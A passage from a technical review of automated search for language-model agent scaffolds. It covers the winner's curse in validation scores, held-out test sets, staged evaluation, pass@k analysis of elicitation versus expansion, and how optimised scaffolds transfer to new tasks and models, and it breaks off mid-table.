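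The union bound can still cover such a search, but it has to count every candidate the search might have produced. Suppose the proposer receives only the number of successes out of 100, which has 101 possible values. Once its own random choices are fixed, there are 101 possible second candidates, $101^2$ possible third candidates, and about $10^{118}$ possibilities in total. With that number in place of 60, the error bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Bringing it back to 0.20 would take about 6,500 tasks. A proposer that reads traces, as in Meta-Harness, receives far more information each round, so the list of possible candidates is longer still.

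These calculations give worst-case bounds, and a typical gap may be much smaller. A language model asked for a better scaffold usually tries to fix a real fault, whereas the table search learned only the answers to its own questions.

### The winner's score

The best score is too high even if nobody changes the candidates after seeing a result, as with the sixty equally good scaffolds in the earlier example. If 50 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 30% and each is scored on 90 independent questions, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.3\times 0.7/90}$, or 4.8 points. The highest-scoring scaffold will appear to be about 41% accurate, 11 points above its true accuracy.

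The bias grows slowly with the number of candidate scaffolds. It would be about 7 points with 10 candidates and 15 with 500. Using four times as many questions would halve it.

The candidates usually do differ in true accuracy, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true accuracies of the 50 scaffolds are spread around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer will on average score about 46%, which is 16 points above the mean, but have a true accuracy of about 38%, which is 8 points above it.

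*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in searches that reuse the same selection tasks. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions over 20 generations, with four rewrites in each, and the search kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction. Another 600 questions, which the search never used, gave a good estimate of true accuracy. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks, depending on the setting, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

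Most of the rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite often improved on a one-sentence starting instruction, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the instruction they would replace. When good changes are this rare, a large share of the candidates that look good are bad ones that scored well by chance.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA's validation scores. The table shows the gains after 1,000 scored runs with 16 validation questions and Qwen3.5-4B as the target model. In TREC the model classifies questions by type, and in Banking77 it classifies bank customers' messages.

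| Task | Gain on the validation questions (points) | Gain on 600 other questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. The GEPA results given earlier came from separate test sets, so none of this casts doubt on them. But when an engineer runs such an optimiser on only a few examples, the score it reports is unreliable.

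Gains measured during searches over agent scaffolds are overstated too. In one search described in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), three candidates scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search accepted them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when they were run again. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, 115 of 162 final candidates scored lower on the test set than the best validation score in their search.

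A lucky score can also stall the search, because later candidates have to beat it. In another search from *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, one unusually high score led to eight rejections in a row, although all eight candidates scored within noise of the scaffold they had to beat. The paper addressed this by measuring each newly accepted scaffold again and comparing later candidates with the second score.

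### What a fresh test set repairs

If a fresh test set is used after the search has fixed the scaffold, the union bound covers only one program, regardless of how many candidates the search tried or what information it used. Keeping the estimation error below 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes 738 tasks, compared with 19 million for the guarantee that covers every program.

Even a small test set makes a reported gain more accurate. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 questions that the search had not used. This took a tenth as many runs as the search and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is still about as large as many of the measured gains. Telling apart instructions that differ by a few points would take a few hundred questions.

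The test set gives this protection only once, because a team that revises the scaffold after a disappointing test score and tests again has started to search on the test set. When there are too few tasks to set some aside permanently, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes splitting them repeatedly into one part for choosing a scaffold and another for scoring it. The average score over the splits estimates how well the whole procedure of searching and then deploying the winner will perform.

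A test set corrects the reported number, but only after the search has chosen its scaffold, which may be a poor one. Stricter rules for accepting a candidate didn't help Hu and Tang. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lowered the final gain on TREC by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another, because the search rejected many useful rewrites along with the harmful ones. Using 256 selection tasks instead of 16 raised the real gain on TREC by 10.5 and 6.4 points for the same two models, but made no clear difference on GSM8K, where there was little room for improvement.

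Held-out tasks from the same benchmark also share its quirks. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work on specific tasks from shortcuts that work across a benchmark. A held-out set exposes the first kind, which raises scores more on the search tasks, but not the second, which raises both scores equally. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), evolved scaffolds did almost perfectly on held-out ALFWorld tasks, including types of task that were absent from the search. Much of that success came from knowledge about the benchmark that a stronger proposer had written into the scaffold.

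### Evolved scaffolds against a majority vote

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether elaborate search methods find better scaffolds than simple ones. It compared ADAS, the archive-based search described earlier, with ShinkaEvolve and independent random sampling. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source program search from 2025 that maintains several populations of programs, chooses parents from them automatically, and uses several language models to write new programs. Independent random sampling asks a model for a scaffold many times, with no information about earlier attempts, and keeps the one with the best score.

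| Method | Proposer | Scaffold evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | GPT-4o | Up to 90, over 30 generations |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet | About 60, over 75 generations |
| Independent random sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 |

The target model was GPT-4.1 nano, and a scaffold could call it at most ten times per question. The searches ran each scaffold three times on each of the 30 questions in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Each scaffold therefore had 90 scored answers, much like the example of 50 equally good scaffolds, except that these answers covered only 30 different questions. The test set was AIME 2025. For comparison, Gideoni and colleagues wrote two scaffolds by hand, one that took a majority vote over five answers and one that took it over ten.

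On the 2025 questions, all three search methods scored more than ten points lower than they had on the 2024 questions, and lower than a plain majority vote. The 2025 competition was probably harder, but the hand-designed voting methods lost only about five points, so difficulty explains perhaps half of the drop.

Gideoni and colleagues then ran the finished scaffolds ten times on each question. The scores on AIME 2024 fell for every search method, even though the questions and scaffolds were the same, so part of each original score was due to luck in the model's random outputs. ShinkaEvolve selects parents from a population of earlier scaffolds, but on the test questions, a run of its scaffold beat a run of the best of 50 independently sampled scaffolds with a probability of only 0.49.

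### Staged evaluation and the probability of dominance

More runs would reduce the noise but are expensive. With a majority vote over five answers, ten runs of AIME 2025 still leave a standard deviation of more than one point. Reducing it to half a point would take over 60 runs of each question, more than 20 times the usual three. Scoring one scaffold already costs between $1 and $10, and Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a $300 ADAS search covers about 50 scaffolds.

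Staged evaluation, also called an evaluation cascade, gives every scaffold a short test and only the promising ones a longer one. Collecting 90 answers from each of 50 scaffolds and another 300 from each of the best five would take 6,000 answers, compared with 15,000 if all 50 gave 300. If the 50 scaffolds were equally good, as in the earlier example, and the final choice used only the 300 new answers to independent questions, the bias in the winner's score would fall from 11 points to about 3. Rerunning the same 30 questions would reduce the bias less, because extra runs can't make up for a small sample of questions.

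The second remedy changes how the search compares candidates. The probability of improvement, which Gideoni and colleagues take from earlier work on reinforcement learning, is the chance that one run of scaffold A scores higher than one run of scaffold B, with a tie counting as half. The probability of dominance extends this to the chance that one run of A beats one run of every other scaffold, with tied top scorers sharing the credit. The search can estimate it by taking one recorded score from each scaffold, checking whether A's is the highest, and repeating this for every combination or a large random sample of them.

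Suppose three scaffolds have each completed three runs.

| Scaffold | Scores in three runs (%) | Average (%) | Probability of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 44, 48 | 44 | 10/27 = 0.37 |
| B | 42, 42, 45 | 43 | 8/27 = 0.30 |
| C | 38, 41, 50 | 43 | 9/27 = 0.33 |

There are 27 ways to take one score from each of the three candidates. A has the highest score in ten of them, slightly more than the nine expected by chance. These probabilities give the search almost no basis for a choice, so it should run all three again, whereas ranking by average would have chosen A.

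With both remedies, independent random sampling found a better scaffold, and its advantage carried over to the test questions. Better measurement had removed most of the harm from choosing scaffolds that scored well by luck. But the new scaffold was only about as good as the handmade vote over ten answers, which takes a few minutes to write and which it beat with probability 0.495.

*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses staged evaluation in every round of a search over coding and assistant agents. Several new candidates and the current scaffold run on the same small batches of tasks. After each batch, the search drops the weakest candidates and gives the survivors new tasks. The current scaffold stays in until the end, and a candidate replaces it only by scoring strictly higher. Staged evaluation found nearly the best candidate with 60% fewer validation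 runs.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, a round lowers the scaffold's expected score by at most twice the error margin of the last stage. The theorem covers a single round and a fixed pool of validation tasks. It does not extend to a series of rounds because later proposals depend on earlier scores from the same pool, the same problem that undermined the calculation for 60 candidates.

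### Which claims the experiment undermines

Gideoni and colleagues' result is most damaging to claims that a method's archive, populations or parent selection produce better scaffolds. Such a claim needs a comparison with independent sampling from the same proposer, and few papers include one. Two experiments described earlier also count against such claims. El and colleagues found that showing ADAS its full archive did not help, and Best-of-N beat two evolutionary methods in Lee and colleagues' text-classification search. Gideoni and colleagues' experiment also casts doubt on small leads over handmade scaffolds when the search and the final score are both based on about 100 answers.

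The experiment gives less reason to doubt large gains on separate test tasks. Selection bias of the size seen here could not have produced the 57-point rise on ARC-AGI that Agrawal, Lee and colleagues reported. The experiment also doesn't test methods in which the proposer reads full traces, such as Meta-Harness, which was well ahead of Best-of-N in the same text-classification search.

Several features of the experiment favour the majority vote. AIME questions have a single short answer, which suits voting, and a vote over ten answers uses all ten allowed calls. A scaffold that uses some of those calls for planning or criticism has fewer left for independent answers. GPT-4.1 nano is also a very weak model by the standards of late 2026, and may have been unable to follow more ambitious designs or criticise its own work usefully. With about 50 candidates and 30 search questions, the search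 was unlikely to find a rare good design or to distinguish it from the others.

The comparison between search methods isn't perfectly even either. ADAS had an older proposer than the other two, although Gideoni and colleagues report that with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ADAS did worse and its scaffolds often crashed. The figure of 0.49 comes from rerunning finished scaffolds, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if both searches were run again.

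The same paper suggests that the value of feedback depends on the task. In machine-learning competitions, programs almost never ran at the first attempt, so even the simple methods needed a step for repairing errors. With that step, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, in only three of ten cases. A slightly more complex method, which showed the proposer a few random programs from the previous generation, did so in six.

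Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran a similar comparison with much stronger target models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the starting scaffold averaged 68.2%. Making five attempts at each task and letting the model pick one raised the average to 72.3%. Five rounds of AHE, the search that checks edits against predictions, gave 67.4%, even though it searched on the same tasks used for the final evaluation. Neither method had access to test results in this comparison. With access to them, AHE's average for a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. This was a lighter search than the original, which had ten rounds and at least two runs per task. Still, a weak target model can't fully explain the AIME result.

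Long games gave the opposite result. Wang and colleagues compared letting the model revise its scaffold separately for each game with spending the same budget on repeated attempts in a fixed scaffold, each informed by the last. Revising the scaffold raised the score by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and by 11% on the games in another benchmark, EdgeBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit this search because they are hard, work in unfamiliar ways and give detailed feedback throughout. On an AIME question, the only feedback is whether the final answer is right.

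## Do optimised scaffolds extend what a model can do, and do they transfer?

A gain that holds up on separate test tasks can come about in two ways. Kim and colleagues call it elicitation when the new scaffold succeeds more often on tasks that the model already solved sometimes, and expansion when it solves tasks that the model never solved before. Both help someone who can run an agent only once. Elicitation helps much less when someone can make many attempts and check the results, because they need only one success per task. The same is true for anyone collecting successful runs as training data.

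### Reading pass@k curves

Suppose a seed scaffold solves half of the tasks with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the other half. Scaffold A raises the probability to 0.8 on the same tasks. Scaffold B leaves it at 0.2 but also solves another quarter of the tasks with the same probability.

| Scaffold | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 10.0 | 29.5 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
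| A | 40.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| B | 15.0 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 75.0 |

A is far ahead of B at one attempt, but B overtakes it at five. A's curve starts high and flattens at the seed's ceiling, which is the pattern of pure elicitation. B's curve stays above the seed's at every number of attempts, which indicates expansion.

Real curves are harder to read. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so whether a task counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts. Guessing is also more likely to succeed when there are many attempts. If a question has 22 possible answers, 64 random guesses will include the right one 95% of the time.

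### Mostly elicitation in text classification

Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer and up to 40 candidates per search. They compared the optimised scaffold with its seed and with a stronger reference, the seed scaffold around either a larger model or the same model at higher reasoning effort.

| Tasks | Target model | Stronger reference | Test tasks | Attempts per task |
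|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three text-classification datasets | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 412 | 64 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 300 | 128 |
| AppWorld | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 168 | 128 |

The classification datasets are the three that Lee and colleagues used: diseases (Symptom2Disease), criminal charges (LawBench) and chemical ingredients (USPTO). One search produced a single scaffold for all of them.

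| Dataset | Attempts | 20B, seed (%) | 20B, optimised (%) | 120B, seed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| LawBench | 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| USPTO | 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, the optimised scaffold puts the 20B model 16 points ahead of the 120B model at one attempt, but the 120B model overtakes it at 11 attempts and leads by 4 points at 64. Out of 100 cases, the 20B model solved 53 at least once with the seed scaffold and 56 with the optimised one, gaining seven cases and losing four. The 49 cases solved with both scaffolds account for 21.0 of the 25.1 points gained at one attempt, so most of the gain is elicitation of ability the model already had.

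Even the small rise in coverage is fragile. The optimised scaffold builds a memory of labelled examples, which Kim and colleagues normally rebuilt for each attempt. When they built it once and reused it, accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, but coverage on LawBench fell back to 53%. Optimising a scaffold for the 120B model raised its LawBench accuracy from 28.0% to 38.7%, while its coverage went from 60% to 59%.

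Coverage in these experiments also depends on how much the attempts differ. The classifiers ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in a model's output, so attempts differed mainly because the prompts did. The seed scaffold drew new examples at random every time, which probably helped its coverage. On Symptom2Disease, which has 22 possible diseases, all three systems end up at about 95% coverage, which random guessing would also reach, so those figures are not evidence for or against expansion.

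### Hard tasks and new information

The scaffold can use a search engine in HotpotQA and a set of simulated apps in AppWorld. Over all tasks, the optimised scaffolds stayed close to the stronger references even at 128 attempts. Kim and colleagues then looked only at the tasks that the benchmarks label as hard. The table shows the share of these tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts, for two scaffold searches on each benchmark.

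| Hard tasks | Seed (%) | Optimised (%) | Stronger reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7 | 70.7 and 73.2 | 78.0 |
| AppWorld | 82.5 | 88.9 and 92.1 | 92.1 |

The percentages are based on 41 HotpotQA questions and 63 AppWorld tasks. The optimised scaffolds added at most one question on HotpotQA, and four and six tasks on AppWorld. No selected scaffold beat the reference on hard tasks on either benchmark, at any number of attempts.

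Giving hard HotpotQA questions more weight in the search did not change this. Accuracy on them at one attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. The larger model's lead in coverage is only two questions, so it may be due to chance. The lack of expansion on HotpotQA is a firmer result, since several searches, including one aimed at hard questions, found almost none.

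The scoring rule affects how much a scaffold seems to gain. Under exact matching, "Marcy Playground was formed first" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground", and the 32B model scored below the 8B model. A search that uses exact matching can therefore raise its score just by getting the model to answer in the right format. Kim and colleagues used a looser evaluation rule that accepted a response if it contained the answer and a language model judged it correct. Repeating the searches with this rule gave the same pattern on hard tasks.

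One HotpotQA question shows how real expansion can happen. The answer depends on a Wikipedia abstract about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The seed scaffold's second search restated the question and never retrieved the abstract in 128 attempts, and the model reported that the documents did not mention the producer. The optimised scaffold's second search used the linking name found in the first results. It retrieved the abstract in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

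Voting over final answers could not have fixed this unless the model remembered the fact, because the information was missing from every prompt. In a classification task, the scaffold can only select and arrange material it already has. With a search engine or an app, a better action brings in new information, and a task the system had almost no chance of solving can become one it almost always solves. The system can then do more, although the model itself is no more capable. This may be why GPT-OSS-20B in an optimised scaffold solved 89.0% of the HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for the 120B model in the seed scaffold.

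*ReCreate* (2026) makes a broader claim about expansion, based on the results of five GPT-4o scaffolds on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. Fifty-two issues were solved by all five scaffolds, and the best scaffold missed 37 that at least one other solved. *ReCreate* concludes that each scaffold leads the model to different solvable problems. But repeated runs of a single scaffold also solve different sets of issues. If every issue had a 50% chance of being solved on each run, only 3% of issues would be solved in all five of five runs of the same scaffold. Separating this effect from real differences in what the scaffolds can solve would require repeated runs of all five.

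### Transfer to new tasks

ADAS gave the first evidence, in 2024, that scaffolds found by search could work on other tasks. Hu and colleagues took the three best scaffolds from their search on MGSM, a set of multilingual mathematics problems, and ran them unchanged on other benchmarks with GPT-3.5. The gains over handmade scaffolds were largest on the tasks most similar to MGSM. On GSM8K, also school mathematics, the three scaffolds scored between 64.5% and 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best handmade scaffold. On the reading benchmark DROP, they scored between 70.4 and 71.9, above the best handmade scaffold's 65.8 but well below the 79.4 from a search on DROP itself. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they did no better than handmade scaffolds.

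Lee and colleagues tested their text-classification scaffold on nine datasets that the search had not used. The scaffold still received labelled examples from each new dataset, so this tested its method for choosing and arranging examples. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 69.6% for a prompt with 32 examples, and it added fewer tokens to the prompt than ACE did. Its whole lead over ACE came from three datasets (purposes of scientific citations, Amazon reviews and hate speech on Twitter), and on the other six it averaged about one point below ACE.

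Kim and colleagues tried their own classification scaffold on three of the same nine datasets. With one attempt, it scored slightly higher than its seed on FiNER (financial figures) and GoEmotions (emotions in online comments), but not on Banking77 (bank customers' messages). With two attempts, it scored lower than the seed on both FiNER and GoEmotions. With 64 attempts, it trailed the seed by 6.0, 8.0 and 11.3 points on the three datasets.

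Random guessing would reach high coverage on FiNER and GoEmotions with that many attempts, so the results at eight attempts are more informative. On Banking77, where eight random guesses would succeed only 10% of the time, the optimised scaffold reached 80.1% coverage and the seed reached 91.1%. The optimised scaffold also trailed the seed on the other two datasets, by 3.3 and 5.2 points.

The scaffold's code explains at least part of the failure on Banking77. It chooses a prompt template by the number and average length of the labels, and the template for long lists of short labels allows several answers separated by semicolons. This suits LawBench, where a defendant can face several charges, but a Banking77 message has exactly one label. For "I need a new card and I live in the United States", the model gave two labels, one of them correct, and scored zero. No search task penalised the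 assumption that a long list of short labels permits several answers, but an engineer could have spotted it by reading the code.

Coding scaffolds can fail to transfer too. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then tested the resulting scaffold on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks from other projects. The target model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The new scaffold raised the score on the search tasks by 2.0 points but lowered the DeepSWE score from 73.2% to 69.0%.

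A strong starting point makes such losses more likely. Let $p_0$ be the original success rate, $r$ the share of failures that the new scaffold rescues, and $q$ the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the score is

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q,$$

which is positive only if $q/r < (1-p_0)/p_0$. If the original scaffold succeeds 73% of the time, a new one that rescues half of the failures can spoil up to 18% of the successes before the score falls. At 95%, it can spoil only 2.6%. In this experiment, Meta-Harness rescued about 47% of failures and spoiled about 23% of successes. Some of both would happen if the same scaffold simply ran twice, but luck alone would not favour losses over gains.

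Xia and colleagues' own method, TransHarness, is designed to turn fewer successes into failures. It compares a successful and a failed run of the same task and writes a rule for when the agent should stop and recheck its work against the task's requirements. It discards rules that fire on nearly every task or that depend on the solution to the task they came from. This raised the DeepSWE score to 76.4%, although the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points. Replacing the advice to recheck with a fixed correction lowered the score to 65.5%, well below the original scaffold's. Rules drawn from 25 or 50 source tasks also lowered the score, and only those from 75 or 100 raised it.

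### Transfer to new models

Lee and colleagues also tested transfer between models, using a scaffold that helps with olympiad mathematics by retrieving similar problems from a collection of more than 500,000 solved ones. Across five models and 200 new problems, average accuracy with the scaffold was 4.7 points higher than without retrieval and 1.3 points higher than with BM25, a standard keyword search.

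The paper describes all five models as held out, but the winning scaffold was chosen by its search-set score with GPT-OSS-20B, so only the other four were new to it. Leaving out GPT-OSS-20B changes the average gain over no retrieval only slightly, from 4.7 points to about 5.1, and the gains on the other four range from 1.6 for GPT-5.4 mini to 8.7 for GPT-5.4 nano. More importantly, plain BM25 already provides 3.4 of the 4.7 points. The search itself added only 1.3, which is small for 200 problems with three attempts each.

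This scaffold may have transferred because its learned rules are mostly about mathematics. For a combinatorics problem, it fetches 20 solved problems, removes near-duplicates and shows the model the three that rank best on similarity and difficulty. For geometry, it relies more on the closest matches. These rules do not depend on how a particular model behaves.

Agent scaffolds often depend on such habits, and they have transferred less consistently. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) moved scaffolds between models on SEC-bench, a software-security benchmark. The scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Gemma-4-31B gained more, 32.2 points, from a scaffold built for it.

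Most other reports from 2026 are positive. *MemoHarness* (2026) moved a scaffold found with GPT-5.3-Codex to six other models, and all of them improved on Terminal-Bench, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on held-out tasks. But an optimised scaffold can give another model almost no gain. *AutoSaddler* (2026) optimised scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.6 and ran them on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, Haiku scored 30.0% in the default scaffold, 30.2% in the one from Meta-Harness and 35.6% in the one from AutoSaddler. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, scaffolds usually kept only part of their gain on models that the search had not used.

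These results suggest that a scaffold optimised for another model is a reasonable starting point but needs testing against the new model's existing scaffold. A small further search may be worthwhile, since a scaffold fitted to the new model can perform even better.

### Do stronger models make a scaffold unnecessary?

Training has already replaced some scaffolding, such as prompts to reason step by step. In principle, a model might learn to do internally whatever a scaffold makes it do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studies this by treating a model and its scaffold as a teacher and training a student model of the same size to reproduce their combined behaviour. It considers two possible obstacles: the student may need to be larger than the original model, or it may need more reasoning steps.

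The ADAS experiments are an early sign that a stronger model changes what a scaffold needs to supply. On ARC puzzles, the three best scaffolds scored within a point of each other with GPT-3.5. With Claude Sonnet, two scored 38.7% and 39.7%, about the same as the best handmade scaffold at 39.3%, while the third, which had simpler feedback and more rounds of revision, scored 48.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needed elaborate feedback because it was worse at judging and refining its own answers.

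*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compares a general agent with a handmade scaffold for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Agents score higher by finishing levels in fewer actions.

| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised scaffold | Lead (points) | Relative cost of specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 53.2 | 26 | 6.8 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 71.1 | 21 | 4.0 times |
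| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8 | 1.7 times |

The scaffold's lead shrinks as the model improves, but it grows as a share of the points missing from a score of 100, from 35% in the first row to 79% in the last. The scaffold also uses more computation in every row, so some of its lead may come from extra reasoning rather than better organisation.

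The specialised scaffold supplied no additional game rules. One of its parts automatically restarts a level when the game is over, which the general agent was already instructed to do. Adding just this part to a slightly improved general agent closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. Even a strong model may not reliably follow a procedure in its instructions, and code can ensure that it happens.

*StarHarness* (2026) evolved a scaffold with GPT-5.4, then ran it unchanged with the next model generation, GPT-5.5, on three benchmarks of business and IT work.

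| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, original | GPT-5.4, evolved | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 40.0 | 75.0 | 50.8 | 78.7 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 23.3 | 43.7 | 37.8 | 48.5 |
| AutomationBench | 57.1 | 83.2 | 59.6 | 84.9 |

On all three benchmarks, the older model in the evolved scaffold beat the newer model in the original one. The evolved scaffold removed about the same share of failures with both models on ITBench and AutomationBench, and a smaller share with GPT-5.5 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where GPT-5.5 also ran at a higher reasoning effort. The scores cover the full benchmarks, which may include tasks used in the search, so the absolute gains could be too high. The original scaffolds also left a lot of room for improvement.

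Other scaffolds lose more of their value. In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised GLM-5's score on coding tasks by 17.3 points, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's by only 2.6 and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash's by 0.3. Gemini 3.7 Flash still gained 6.4 points on office tasks. The newer model may therefore have absorbed nearly all of the scaffold's benefit for coding but only part of it for office work, although a poor fit between the scaffold and the model could also explain these scores.

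A stronger model can also make better use of a scaffold. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six target models with skills that a search had written from earlier runs. The table shows each model's original success rate and its largest gain with any of three proposers.

| Target model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Gain (points) | SkillsBench (%) | Gain (points) |
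|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 25.6 | 5.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, mid-strength models gained the most. The weakest model often failed to use the help. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in only 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those, while Opus opened one in 96% and followed it in 76%. The paper attributes the strongest models' small gains to a ceiling effect, but that can't fully explain the SkillsBench results, where Opus still failed about three quarters of the tasks and gained more than Sonnet.

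## What decides whether a search succeeds and repays its cost?

A scaffold search costs money whether or not it finds anything better. Its result depends on the proposer, the seed scaffold, the information the proposer receives and the target model's ability to use the changes. Even a clear improvement can lose money if few people use it or if it makes each run much more expensive.

### Five proposers on four tasks

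For each task, *HarnessOpt-Bench* (August 2026) fixes the seed, the target model and the evaluation budget, and varies the proposer. It tested five proposers: Kimi K3, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra). Each worked in three coding agents: OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and its own developer's product. With four tasks and three repeats, that made 180 searches. The proposer in Meta-Harness works inside a fixed loop, but these proposers also decided what to test, on which tasks, and when to stop.

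The measure is the normalised gain defined earlier,

$$g = \frac{\mathcal{E}(H^+) - \mathcal{E}(H_0)}{1 - \mathcal{E}(H_0)},$$

where $H_0$ is the seed, $H^+$ is the scaffold that the proposer submits and $\mathcal{E}$ is the score on the test tasks. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about company documents, the seed scored 34.1%. That left 65.9 points to gain, so a gain of 0.67 means a final score of about 78%.

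The table averages each model's gain over its three coding agents. The ranks use only the two agents that all five models shared.

| Proposer | Average rank | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
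| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.9 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Opus 5 is clearly first and Terra last, but three runs per combination are too few to rank the middle three. A developer's own coding agent gave its model no consistent advantage, beating OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and mini-SWE-agent in 6 of 20.

Newer models were better at this job. The benchmark also tested five successive releases from each of two families, Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released over eight months. The latest release beat the earliest in every comparison, and in each series at least three of the four later releases improved on the one before.

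The gains look less impressive when compared with scaffolds that anyone can download. The benchmark ran five of these unmodified with the same target models. The last column below shows the highest gain of any proposer and coding agent, averaged over three searches and converted into a score.

| Task | Seed (%) | Best downloaded scaffold (%) | Best search result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34.1 | 73.4 | 78 |
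| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.2 | 70.1 | 76 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24.1 | 60.7 | 45 |
| GAIA | 0.0 | 50.8 | 45 |

On two of the four tasks, using an existing agent would have worked better than running the best of these searches from the benchmark's simple seeds.

Most of the submitted scaffolds fell short of their search's best validation score, and their gains usually shrank with other target models. How much they shrank depended on the model. On OfficeQA, the scaffolds that Opus 5 wrote in mini-SWE-agent had an average gain of 0.67 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the search's target model, but 0.46 with Grok Build 0.1 and 0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini. On Terminal-Bench, the gain of its best group of scaffolds fell from 0.28 to about zero. In 24 of 356 transfer tests, the scaffold scored zero for a trivial reason: the new model's interface rejected its requests, for example over an unsupported setting.

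### A good seed leaves less to find

GAIA's seed was a skeleton that could not answer any question, so any working agent counted as a gain. To test how much this mattered, *HarnessOpt-Bench* repeated the searches on two tasks with stronger seeds. Each row averages 45 searches, and the final scores are calculated from the gains.

| Task | Seed scaffold | Seed score (%) | Mean gain | Mean final score (%) |
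|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Non-working skeleton | 0.0 | 0.31 | 31 |
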